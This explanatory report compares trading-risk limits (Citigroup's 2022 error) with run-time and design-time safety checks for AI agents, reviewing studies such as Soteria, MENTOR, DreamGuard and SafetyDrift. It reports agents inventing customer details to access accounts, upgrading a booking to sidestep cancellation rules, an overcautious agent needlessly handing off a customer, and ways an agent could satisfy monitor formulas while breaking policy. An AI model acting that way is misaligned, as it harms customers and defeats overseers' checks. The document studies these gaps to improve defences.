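Citigroup's London trading business had more automatic limits, and they stopped most of a much larger mistake. On 2 May 2022 a trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for value. Each unit was worth thousands of dollars, so the basket came to $444 billion.

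The trader checked a field that normally displayed the basket's value. A data feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected size of the sale. Other fields displayed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

The software then opened a window containing 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Some concerned hard blocks, which a trader could not override. Most concerned soft blocks, and the trader dismissed these all at once without reading them, which the software allowed. A soft block on the basket's total value should have been especially useful, but because of the missing data, its message said only that the software could not find the total. A final window did show the remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

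| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected more because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The rest went to a trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended some of these during trading | 242 | $163 billion |

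The algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the day, so the trader had time to notice the error and cancel the remaining orders after about 14 minutes. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The hard blocks applied to each order separately, with limits of $2 billion or 200 million shares. The 291 orders that got past them averaged about $670 million, although the whole basket should have totalled $58 million. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced a hard block on the total value of a basket in 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion, but nobody had extended the control to the London desk. The mistaken basket was more than 100 times that limit, so the same control in London would have stopped every order.

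Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, and did not review it until after the error. The FCA concluded that the 5% threshold would have reduced the amount sold.

People monitoring the trades did worse than the automatic controls. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While the market fell, staff on that desk called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why. A separate team raised the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders.

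The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks, imposed a further £33.9 million in its *Final Notice* (2024). Citigroup was evidently able to introduce the necessary limits quickly once it saw the need for them. Within eleven days of the error, it had added a $4 billion hard block for baskets in London, cut the limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million, and restored the 5% price threshold.

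### What regulators were still finding in 2026

The American and European rules still apply in 2026, and regulators' recent work has focused on how firms set and maintain their limits. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and the national regulators it coordinates reviewed these controls together in 2024, after a sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that their practices often differed and were not always robust. The briefing is non-binding guidance.

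ESMA's guidance also treats an order as algorithmic trading when a computer has set its price, quantity or timing but a trader has to authorise it. This seems sensible, since human approval provided little protection in the Citigroup error.

FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, publishes an annual report on problems found in its oversight of firms. *Market Access Rule*, a section of the 2026 report, lists several that resemble the failures at Knight and Citigroup. Some firms set limits that were unreasonable for their business, or could not document why they had chosen them. Some raised a customer's credit limit during the day without proper approval, or lacked an adequate procedure for restoring the original limit. Others exempted certain order types from their price checks. Some also relied on several separate control systems without considering the combined activity, so a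 customer could send an excessive number of messages across different connections without any single system detecting it.

FINRA doesn't report how many firms had each problem, so readers can't tell from the list whether controls are improving. It recommends that staff who release an order after a soft block record their reasons, and that a supervisor separately review those decisions. It also recommends that firms have substitute data ready in case a price is missing, which might have helped Citigroup's trader. Finally, it advises firms to test whether their limits would stop mistaken orders in different situations, such as a large order for a rarely traded share.

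### Which parts would work for an airline agent

Hard limits, such as a $1,000 cap on each refund, carry over easily to an airline's refund agent. The rule against customers controlling their own limits also carries over. An agent that can edit its refund limits is like a hedge fund that controls its own trading limits, so the airline should keep the settings where the agent can't change them.

Cumulative limits are at least as important, because a software fault may repeat a small mistake thousands of times. Suppose the agent normally refunds $20,000 an hour, and the airline blocks further refunds once the total for the past hour reaches $60,000. If a fault makes the agent pay every refund ten times, it will reach the limit in about 13 minutes, because the past hour's total already includes $20,000 of normal refunds. A storm that grounds dozens of flights could also take the total past $60,000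 with legitimate refunds, so staff would have to raise the limit for the day and restore it afterwards. Citigroup left its pandemic setting in place for more than two years, so the airline would do better to make temporary increases expire automatically.

The airline could also copy the European stop switch, but it would need to decide which steps its agent should complete before stopping. Cancelling an unexecuted order leaves a trader with the shares and money they already had. But if the airline stops its agent after it has cancelled a passenger's old flight and before it has booked the new one, the passenger has no flight. European rules similarly require trading firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market. Staff also need to know when to use the switch. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians tried to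 repair the program while it was still trading.

The approach is much weaker for hazards that don't appear in a few numbers. In the FIX Trading Community's standard message format for trading, the codes for these European checks include price, value and quantity. A program can read those fields without interpreting the purpose of the order. But a plan to email a passenger's itinerary to her violent former husband involves no payment, so it would pass every refund limit. The airline could add a rule that the agent may send itineraries only to the address on the booking, but that would not help if he had made the booking himself.

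Trading also has the advantage that a broker can measure much of the possible harm in money. It can add up the exposure from thousands of orders and compare the total with its available capital. An airline has no similar way to add up a $200 overpayment, a disclosed address and a missed funeral. It could score each one, but people would have to make difficult judgements about the scores before a program could add them.

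Even in trading, regulators don't expect the fast checks to catch everything. A trader can manipulate a market through a series of orders that each pass every limit, and detecting this may require someone to work out what the trader was trying to do. European firms therefore also run surveillance software over their orders and completed trades, and staff investigate anything suspicious. The software may deliver its alerts as late as the next trading day. That may be soon enough to investigate a manipulated share price, but if an airline's agent sends out a passenger's itinerary, the airline can't take the information back when it finds out the next day.

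## Ways of checking each plan an AI agent proposes

A program can easily enforce a refund cap because it only has to compare two numbers. To stop an agent from emailing an itinerary to the wrong person, the program has to identify whose information the email contains and who will receive it. Engineers who build AI agents have tried two ways of checking every plan or action. Some work out rules in advance and have a program enforce them, while others have an AI model judge actions case by case.

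### Tracking where private information goes

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the rules by STPA and enforcing them with information-flow control, a computer security technique that labels data and stops it from going anywhere the labels forbid.

Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change an event and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to the user's colleagues reveals what the appointment is for. Nobody attacked the system, and the agent used only its intended functions.

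This version of STPA starts with the people affected. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss. The other people at the meeting value prompt notice, so a late message is a loss too. The analysts look for behaviour that could cause each loss, write a requirement against it, and then restate the requirement as a condition on tool calls that a program can test. For the calendar agent they get two:

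- an email must leave out any data that is private from its recipient;
- after every change to an event, the agent must email everyone attending.

The second condition covers a missing action, which a filter on outgoing emails would never notice.

The program that enforces these conditions runs outside the agent. It can block a sequence of calls, require it, allow it, or ask the user to confirm it. Doshi and colleagues want it to ask only in doubtful or serious cases, because people who have to confirm everything get used to clicking "yes". For example, Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings without reading them, and the error was expensive.

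The program also needs to know what each tool does and how sensitive its data is. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that makes these descriptions optional. Doshi and colleagues would require them, with labels for what the tool can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether anyone has verified its output. An airline's booking tool could then mark an itinerary as private to the traveller, and the program would refuse to send it to anyone else, including a violent former husband who had paid for the ticket. Somebody would still have to realise during the STPA that the person who booked the ticket may not be the traveller, and may be a danger to them.

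So far the evidence comes from a formal model written in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a chosen length. The analyser quickly found a leak in the model without the rules but found none once they were added, and the modelled agent could still create an event, move it and tell the attendees. No real agent was tested, and the program that would intercept real tool calls is future work.

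Building it will be hard, because once an AI model has read a private event title, anything it writes afterwards may draw on that title. One cautious option in the proposal is to forbid all emails after the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list events to find a clash, so this rule would also block the notices that the second condition requires.

### How Soteria proves a plan before running it

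Soteria, the system that builds plans for airline requests out of stored procedures, has been tested with commercial AI models. Its developers first turn a company's written policy into formulas. An AI model drafts the formulas from the policy and the tool descriptions. People then check the policy clause by clause to make sure every rule about changing data has at least one formula, and add any that are missing. This took a few hours for each of three domains and produced 24 formulas for an airline, 33 for an online shop and 41 for a mixed set of computer tasks.

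One airline formula requires the agent to check for flown flights before it cancels a booking. In logical notation it is roughly

∀ cancellation c, ∃ flown-flight check f: f came before c, f.booking = c.booking, and f found nothing flown

The developers also keep a library of sub-plans that serve as templates for standard procedures such as cancellation. Each sub-plan has a contract that specifies the inputs it needs and the result it guarantees. Soteria verifies each sub-plan once, at design time. When it checks a larger plan at run time, it can rely on the contracts instead of proving the sub-plans again. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification when the library was available, compared with 38 of 60 when the model had to write everything itself.

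When a request arrives, the AI model writes its plan as a state machine, a diagram of stages with conditions for moving from one to the next. He and colleagues give this faulty plan for a cancellation as an example:

| Stage | Action | Next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Fetch the booking | Check age |
| Check age | Work out the hours since booking | Check rules |
| Check rules | None | Cancel if 24 hours or less, otherwise refuse |
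| Cancel | Cancel the booking | Done |

The plan never checks whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. Soteria translates the plan and the formulas into Dafny, a tool that tries to prove statements about every possible run of a program. The translation logs the calls made along each route through the plan. On the route that ends in "refuse", the log contains no cancellation, so the formula holds. On the route that ends in "done", the log contains one cancellation and no flown-flight checks. The formula requires a check before the cancellation, so the proof fails. Soteria then returns the failed formula to the model, which rewrites the plan before the agent acts on the booking.

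At the same time, Dafny checks that every call meets its tool's conditions, such as a positive amount for a payment, and that the plan cannot get stuck. Here "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours" cover every case, so the agent always has a next step.

The model gets eight attempts to repair its plan. If some formulas are still unproven, Soteria goes ahead with the best version it has and warns the agent about the gaps. Because the agent may also depart from a plan that passed, a monitor checks every call just before it happens. It adds the proposed call to the list of calls already made, tests the relevant formulas on that list, and blocks the call if any fails. This needs no theorem proving, so the delay is negligible. After a block, the agent receives the reason and the plan's remaining steps.

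The guarantee assumes the tools behave as their contracts describe. If the cancellation tool reports success but the booking is still active, the monitor can stop the task only after the cancellation has failed.

### What the tests on 207 tasks measured

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a set of longer jobs with files and documents. They counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking any of the formulas. The table compares how the same models did with only the written policy and under Soteria.

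| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% → 60% | 20% → 35% | 2% → 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% → 62% | 34% → 46% | 2% → 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 70% | 32% → 56% | 5% → 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% → 88% | 46% → 90% | 12% → 19% |

No agent broke any formula under Soteria. Soteria also had the highest success rate in all twelve comparisons with four alternatives, averaging 1.7 times the rate of the best alternative. The closest competitor on some airline tests was AgentSpec, a monitor that checks each tool call against rules but has no plan. He and colleagues gave AgentSpec rules translated from the same formulas.

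The count of zero broken formulas is less impressive than the success rates, because the monitor blocks any call that would break a formula. The zero mainly confirms that the monitor works. The researchers also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. An airline that wrote its rules in a few hours would start with similar mistakes and would have to find them while serving real passengers.

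The published formulas may still miss a few violations of the airline's policy. The policy gives passengers $100 each when their flight is cancelled and $50 each when it is delayed. One formula accepts either amount, and another requires only that the flight was cancelled or delayed, so an agent could pay $100 for a delay without violating them. In one test, an agent without any guard upgraded a booking to business class because the airline lets business passengers cancel, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. But an agent could apparently satisfy the published formulas by upgrading the booking, looking it up again, checking for flown flights and then cancelling.

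Other formulas are stricter than safety requires. For example, an agent commits a violation if it looks up a booking and hands the passenger to a member of staff without checking for flown flights, though this seems to harm no one. This strictness matters most for the Toolathlon results. If violations are ignored, Opus 4.6 completed 30% of those tasks without a guard and 19% under Soteria. Some of the difference may be tasks that the unguarded agent did well enough despite breaking a formula, for example by not reading a file back after saving it.

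The researchers also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks, which gives a better idea of what each part does.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan, no proof | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With proof | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With proof and sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With the monitor as well | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

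Proving the plan correct did little by itself. For GPT-5.4-mini, it removed three of thirteen violations, and the monitor removed the other ten. The same model committed 29 violations in the main test with no plan, so writing a plan seems to have helped more than proving it correct. This makes sense, because an agent that is free to leave its plan can break a rule however good the plan is. He and colleagues did not test the monitor with an unproved plan, which would take less work, so we can't tell how much the proof adds once the monitor is in place.

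Most of these figures come from one attempt at each task. The researchers repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three repairs per plan instead of eight to save money. Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. AgentSpec still let through an average of 4.4 violations per run. On this model, Soteria clearly enforced the rules better, but its higher success rate may be due to chance.

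A passenger would notice the planning time. Planning took a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per turn of the conversation, depending on the model, and 1% of turns took longer than about five to eight seconds. It cost between 0.25 and 1.9 cents per turn. The system makes a new plan every time the passenger replies, so a whole airline task with Opus 4.6 cost 80 cents, compared with 32 cents without a guard.

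Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 and Google's Gemini 4 have since superseded the four models tested. Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four, gained the most on the retail tasks, which suggests that more capable models make better use of a verified plan. They may also break fewer rules without one, so the size of the benefit for current models is uncertain.

### Why blocking an action is often not enough

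Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, got much worse results from a simpler check. They ran 2,970 trials of airline and retail tasks with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In some trials the model acted directly, while in others the same model also checked each proposed action as a verifier and either approved it or sent it back with a reason. Some verifiers had the company's policy in their instructions, and others had only general advice. After three rejections in a row, the program let the last proposal through, but this happened in only 28 trials.

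In the best case, the verifier intercepted 94% of forbidden actions. But the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely in most settings, and 5.3% at best. The checks also increased the number of tokens used (the units of text a model reads and writes) by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8.

The verifier did not cause the low rate of safe success. Without a verifier, GPT-OSS-20B completed 22.7% of the airline tasks and committed at least one violation in each of those. With a verifier that knew the policy, it used nearly three times as much computing and completed 23.3%, again with violations in every one.

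Many of the violations were invented details. In one retail trial, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to give personal information. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test shop's database accepted this, which gave the agent access to an account. Sah and colleagues found invented or untraceable details in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail trials. The 94% interception rate comes from the same model and shop, and the two figures are hard to reconcile unless the interception rate covers a narrower range of violations.

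The John Doe trick would also have satisfied Soteria's retail formulas as published. They require the agent to call a customer look-up tool before it changes an order, but they don't require the name to have come from the customer. This gap may partly explain why agents without any guard kept all the rules in 86% to 90% of retail tasks in Soteria's tests, while GPT-OSS-20B kept the rules used by Sah and colleagues in only about 6% of its retail trials. The models also differed, but violation rates are hard to interpret without knowing which rules were checked.

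Sah and colleagues recommend using an ordinary program to reject any identifier that did not appear earlier in the conversation or in a tool's output. This is a simple form of information-flow control, and it should be more reliable than asking a language model to track where each identifier came from.

After a rejection, the agents also failed to find a safe alternative in nearly 85% of cases, and either repeated themselves or stalled. An agent whose cancellation has just been blocked needs to work out which check it skipped, whether it can still make that check, and what to do if the result is unfavourable. It may already have taken a step that makes the correct route impossible. A plan verified beforehand contains these answers. Dafny has confirmed that every branch leads to a proper ending, which may be a refusal, and the agent can read the next step from the plan.

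A plan also helps an agent that is too cautious to act. In one of Soteria's retail tests, a customer wanted to exchange an item. Opus 4.6 without a guard made eleven look-ups, then transferred her to a member of staff even though it had everything it needed. Across the retail tasks that required a change to an order, it made the right kind of change in only 57%. With a plan that named the action, it made the right kind every time. A monitor that only blocks actions could not have produced this improvement.

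These two studies aren't a fair comparison because Soteria's models were more capable. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test, using a guard that blocks a forbidden call and recommends a permitted one. Three AI agents translate a company's manual into formulas. One drafts the formulas, another invents sequences of actions and labels them as allowed or forbidden, and the third settles disagreements. The process ends when the formulas and the labels agree. That agreement is some evidence that the translation is right, but the agents may all have misread the manual in the same way.

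MENTOR then treats the task as a game between the agent, which chooses tool calls, and the outside world, which determines the results. It works through the game in advance. At every position, it marks the calls after which the agent could no longer be sure of finishing within the rules, and the calls that bring the agent closer to finishing. In the example, the manual requires employees to check the distance before booking any travel and forbids flights under 500 km. If the agent tries to book a train straight away, MENTOR blocks the booking and tells the agent to check the distance for that route first. It also prevents the agent from stopping while a requested booking is outstanding.

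Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with AgentSpec, using their own translation process to write AgentSpec's rules. They had each agent attempt every task five times and estimated how often all five attempts would succeed. With the open model Gemma 4 on retail tasks, the estimate was 16% with no guard, 19% with AgentSpec and 40% with MENTOR. On a set of business operations tasks, it was 51%, 62% and 72%, though the difference between AgentSpec and MENTOR was within the margin of error. Agents under the other guards often kept repeating a blocked call. The comparison is imperfect because MENTOR uses a language model to interpret the tools' replies, while AgentSpec had to rely on keywords and patterns. Even so, it is the best evidence here that advice on what to do next makes a check more useful.

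MENTOR controls only tool calls. If the airline's agent tells a passenger about a refund that doesn't exist, MENTOR has no call to block. Anand and colleagues accept that their method does not suit tasks that involve talking with people.

### A model that scores every step

All the rule-based systems depend on a person or model having written the right rule. A trained judge can in principle recognise a dangerous action that no rule mentions. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, trained a judge to look for danger that builds up over several steps. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and create a public link to it. Each step is routine, but together they make a confidential document public.

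DreamGuard keeps a running summary of the task as a fixed-length list of numbers. When the agent proposes an action, a small neural network predicts how the action would change that summary. DreamGuard uses the prediction to compute two scores, one estimating whether the action would do harm immediately and the other whether the task is heading towards harm within the next few steps. It averages the second score over recent steps, so that a single odd action counts for less than a steady drift, and combines this average with the first score. DreamGuard blocks the action if the score for immediate harm is high and puts it on hold if the combined score is high. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds using examples of safe behaviour, to keep false alarms below a chosen level.

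Unlike a language model, the small network does not have to reread the whole history at every step. A check takes 25 milliseconds on average, compared with six seconds or more for the slowest language-model judges.

On the kind of task it was trained for, DreamGuard stopped 96.3% of the dangerous sequences and raised false alarms on 3.7% of the safe ones. All the percentages from that test are multiples of 1/27, so the test set was probably very small. With the same thresholds, DreamGuard caught 74% to 77% of dangerous sequences on three other sets of tasks and flagged 10% to 29% of safe ones. Lin and colleagues think adjusting the thresholds with examples from the new setting would help. In a live trial with GPT-5.1 as the agent, which OpenAI has since replaced, DreamGuard scored 73% for safety while the agent kept 90% of its usefulness.

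DreamGuard appeals to the airline mainly because nobody has to foresee the exact sequence, but nobody can tell from its output why it stopped a refund. When Soteria's monitor blocks a cancellation, staff can see which formula failed and correct it if it is wrong, whereas a risk score of 0.83 doesn't show them what to correct. DreamGuard also offers no alternative to the action it stops, and the trials with MENTOR suggest that agents cope badly without one.

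### Whether run-time checks can carry the weight of safety

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* that the software around a model should be responsible for an agent's safety, mainly through run-time checks, rather than relying mainly on training. They argue that training uses a limited set of examples, while a deployed agent receives requests that nobody anticipated. Training makes safe behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it, and if someone finds a way round it, there is no other safeguard. They add that an agent's own reports of what it has done are unreliable.

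That software would block dangerous actions, as the monitors in Soteria and MENTOR do, and would not mark a task as finished until it had evidence independent of the agent's own report. A coding agent would have to produce a fresh run of the tests, and the airline's agent would have to produce the payment system's record of the refund. Of the twelve agent systems Ng and colleagues examined, nine recorded changes to files and eleven recorded tool output, but only two had a documented rule requiring such evidence before a task counted as complete.

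They also collected 52 incidents involving AI systems between March 2016 and January 2026, and judged that protective software could have fully prevented 40 and reduced the harm in 11. Only one mainly concerned the model's own goals. A separate list of false claims by AI systems includes one by Air Canada's chatbot, which described a refund policy that the airline didn't have. A tribunal held the airline responsible. A program that compared the chatbot's answer with the published policy before sending it might have caught the error.

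Hindsight makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Once an incident is public, people can easily name a check that would have stopped it, such as the overall limit that Knight Capital lacked. The survey shows that suitable checks could exist for most known incidents, but a company has to choose its checks before an incident happens.

In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) say that monitoring during operation is necessary but can't replace earlier validation. They reviewed 262 papers on testing and assuring agents and similar systems, and found that most of the work on monitoring describes individual safeguards without connecting them to the requirements they serve, to tests in simulation, or to records that an auditor could follow. If a monitor blocks a refund, the airline should be able to explain which hazard the block prevents and how it knows the rule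 is right, and it can't do either from the log of blocked calls alone.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing an agent. These should be stricter or looser depending on how independently the agent acts, how sensitive its work is and how much it can do. An airline that followed this advice might let a new agent answer questions in its first month and issue refunds only after it had passed further tests.

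The two sides are closer than the title of the paper by Ng and colleagues suggests. Ng and colleagues admit that somebody has to define the required evidence for each type of task, which they describe as a one-time engineering job. That is a form of design-time analysis, and the few hours spent on each of Soteria's domains are a rough minimum for how long it might take. When a task has no clear standard of success, such as writing a letter of apology, they would check only the step that has an effect, which is sending the letter. If there is no standard for that step either, and the agent can't safely repeat it, they would ask a person to approve it. An airline with 10,000 plans a day would need 500 approvals a day if 5% of the plans required one.

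## Which hazards each option misses

A person who approves 500 plans a day can catch a hazard only if it shows up in one of those plans, while a team that studies the agent before deployment is limited to the hazards it thinks of. Supporters of each option usually point out what the other misses.

### From 120 questions to 656 billion sequences

If the airline adds tools until its agent can take 30 different actions, STPA's four questions about each action give the analysts 120 headings to work through. Checking what happens when one action follows another means considering 30 × 30 = 900 ordered pairs, which would take 150 hours at ten minutes a pair, or nearly four working weeks. But an eight-step plan can be any of 30⁸ sequences, or about 656 billion. A computer that examined one sequence a second would need more than 20,000 years, even without considering different passengers, dates or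 amounts.

Critics of design-time analysis conclude that it must miss hazards that arise only in long sequences of actions. An evaluator who checks each plan avoids this problem by considering only one sequence at a time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce safe behaviour, similarly points out that run-time rules may block unsafe single actions and still leave open whether the whole task is safe.

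Defenders of design-time analysis reply that analysts don't need to examine every sequence, because they can define a set of safe states and require every action to keep the system inside it. If the system starts in a safe state and a program blocks any action that would lead out of the set, the system stays safe after any number of steps. The analysts then have to get 30 conditions right, one for each action. For example, the limit on total refunds for a booking prevents any sequence of refunds, cancellations and rebookings from taking the total above what the airline owes, provided the program counts every refund.

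This reply holds only if the state records everything the harm depends on. Sending an email is usually harmless, and so is reading a passenger's medical note. But if the agent reads the note first, the email may leak it, and a state made up of bookings and balances does not record whether the agent has read the note. The analysts can fix this by adding an item to the state, such as the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, but only if they realise they need it. The reply also fails if the records are wrong, or if another agent changes the booking between the check and the action. A series of permitted steps can also lead to a dead end, such as a cancelled flight with no seat left on the new one.

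Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tested in *SafetyDrift* whether a small state could replace an agent's whole history. They recorded the most sensitive data the agent had read (five levels), the most powerful kind of tool it had used (four levels) and whether its actions could be undone (three levels), which makes 60 states. Twelve rules assign each state a risk level, from "safe" to "violated". An analyst who considered 30 actions in each state would have 1,800 cases, which is a lot of work but possible.

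They ran an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated tasks, and used most of the runs to estimate how often each risk level led to a violation within a few steps. On the 72 runs held out for testing, a monitor using these estimates caught 36 of 38 violations and flagged 4 of 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step with no memory of earlier ones caught 20 violations and flagged 13 safe runs. When the researchers showed it the three most recent actions, it caught 22 violations and flagged 16 safe runs.

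The comparison favors the monitor, because the researchers defined a violation by the same states that the monitor tracks, while the language model had to decide for itself what counted. The type of task also nearly determined whether a run ended in a violation. All 100 runs on research and communication tasks did, as did 80 of the 100 on data handling, but only 6 of the other 157 did. A rule that flagged every run of those two types, without watching the agent, would have done about as well as the monitor, catching 180 of the 186 violations and flagging 20 of the 171 safe runs. The monitor also can't read the emails, so it could count an agent as having leaked private details even if the agent removed them before sending. The experiment gives some support to the idea that a judge without memory misses hazards that build up over several steps, but it provides little evidence of how well a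 monitor with 60 states would work elsewhere.

### A tank-cleaning job in Korea

Design-time teams also miss hazards because they leave part of the work out of the study. In *Efficiency Analysis of the Integrated Application of Hazard Operability (HAZOP)*, Jung, Kim and Kang (2025) tried three ways of analysing a cleaning job at a chemical plant where a fire and explosion had involved a potassium hydroxide solution.

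| Analysis | Recommendations | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP alone | 11 | 17 |
| JSA, then HAZOP | 134 | 68 |
| HAZOP, then JSA | 183 | 98 |

HAZOP alone also failed to predict the fire and explosion. The sixteenfold difference does not show an equally large advantage for analysing each job, because the three studies did not cover the same parts of the work. HAZOP alone covered only two of the nine sections, those in which operators put in water and potassium hydroxide, and treated them as a single node. The combined study covered all nine. It attributes 147 of its recommendations to HAZOP and 37 to JSA (these add up to 184, one more than the total it reports). Most of the gain therefore came from applying HAZOP to the rest of the job.

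The 37 measures from the JSA are still worth having. A team looking at drawings of pipes could easily overlook measures such as assigning someone to watch each operator and having the lead operator confirm that the hoses have passed a leak test. But the JSA was also done in advance, by a team of managers, operators and technicians who spent five days on it, so the study compares equipment-centred with task-centred analysis much more than early with late. The study also covers only one job, the researchers already knew about the accident, and the number of recommendations from each analysis doesn't show how many hazards it found.

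The airline could make the same mistake if it studied its refund tool but never traced a cancellation from the passenger's first message to the arrival of her money. If the agent works from stored procedures, the airline can correct this before launch.

Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs, describes a similar gap across the industry. It says 70% to 80% of major accidents happen outside normal operation, such as during start-up, shutdown or maintenance, yet more than 80% of the HAZOPs it has audited do not cover those periods properly. The consultancy sells HAZOPs, so it has a reason to stress the gaps in other people's. Still, an airline whose analysts had considered only ordinary days would have the same weakness when a storm closed an airport or the payment system failed.

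### How many hazards people find

Before a British construction crew starts a task, its employer often writes a method statement, which describes how the crew will do the work and usually lists the hazards. In *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects*, Carter and Smith (2006) compared the method statements from three projects with the hazards that the writers should have identified from the knowledge available. At most 6.7% of the statements named all of these hazards. The highest hazard identification levels were 89.9% on a nuclear project, 72.8% on a railway project and 66.5% on a project that combined railway and general construction work.

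Writers who find about 70% of the hazards almost never produce a complete list, as one should expect. If a task has ten hazards and the writer has a 73% chance of listing each one, independently of the others, the list will be complete only 4% of the time. An evaluator of the airline's plans could likewise find most hazards and still pass many plans that contain one it missed.

These percentages depend on who decides which hazards belong on the full list, and people judge the same documents differently. In *Subjectivity in data extraction*, Smith, Beausang and colleagues (2008) asked three people with the same engineering training to read 16 method statements and estimate how likely the hazards were to cause harm. Their estimates differed by more than 30 percentage points on some statements.

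A later American study found lower levels still. Uddin, Albert and colleagues (2020), in *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers*, showed 287 workers from 57 sites two photographs each, drawn from a set of 16, and asked them to name the hazards. Seventeen safety professionals had already listed the hazards in every photograph. The results varied widely with the type of hazard:

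| Type of hazard | Average share of workers who recognised it |
|---|---|
| Gravity, such as a fall from an unprotected edge | 60% |
| Electrical | 44% |
| Temperature | 43% |
| Motion, such as a moving vehicle | 43% |
| Pressure, such as a gas cylinder | 15% |
| Chemical | 9% |
| Radiation | 5% |

Workers looking at a photograph can't smell fumes or ask a colleague what is in a drum, so they might do better on site, and the pattern is probably more useful than the exact figures. Uddin and colleagues suggest that national safety campaigns about falls and electrocution may partly explain it. If so, people find the hazards they have been taught to look for. They also cite research in which checklists led to "tunnel vision", with workers looking only for what was on the list.

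Evidence on design-time methods is just as mixed. *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods* tested HAZOP and three other methods on 51 accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants, plus 18 from a data bank. The researchers worked out which causes the methods would have identified if engineers had applied them to the whole plant, and put the methods' total validity at 0.55. Process Improvement Institute reports trials in which two equally expert HAZOP teams studied the same unit, and each missed only 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found.

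The two results are compatible. Two teams with similar training and the same drawings are likely to overlook the same things, and comparing their lists won't show what both missed. Real incidents are a harder test because they include causes neither team would have thought of. For the same reason, the airline should not be reassured if two copies of the same AI model agree that a plan is safe.

### Plans that are safe alone and harmful together

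An evaluator who studies each plan carefully can still miss a hazard that lies in the combination of plans, as it did on Piper Alpha. Suppose the hold of a small aircraft has room for two powered wheelchairs. Three passengers who use them ask to move to tomorrow's morning flight, and the agent draws up three plans within a minute. Each plan includes a check that the flight has a free seat and the hold has room. All three pass because none of the others has gone through yet, and one passenger will arrive at the airport to find that her wheelchair can't travel.

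Two accidents at American plants in the autumn of 2020 happened this way. *Simultaneous Operations (SIMOPS)* (2023), a bulletin from an industry body, the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), describes one at a Wacker plant in Tennessee. Pipefitters were tightening bolts on a fifth-floor platform while a second crew installed insulation nearby. The pipefitters wore acid suits and full-face respirators in case hydrogen chloride escaped. The insulators had a separate permit, whose issuer had not adjusted their protective equipment for the other job, so they wore flame-resistant clothing and carried only escape respirators. When the gas escaped, the cloud cut the workers off from the only staircase. Three insulators tried to climb down the pipework and fell, and one died.

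Two months earlier, crews from two contractors were working inside two towers joined by a pipe at a paper mill in North Carolina. CSB's *Fire During Hot Work at Evergreen Packaging Paper Mill* (2021) explains that everyone treated the towers as separate spaces and nobody assessed whether the jobs endangered each other. One crew was lining its tower with flammable resin, which hardened too slowly in the cold, so two workers warmed it with an electric heat gun. The gun fell into a bucket of resin and started a fire. That crew escaped, but smoke and flames spread to the second tower and killed two men there. Using the heat gun was not in the original plans, so even a joint review of them might have missed the hazard.

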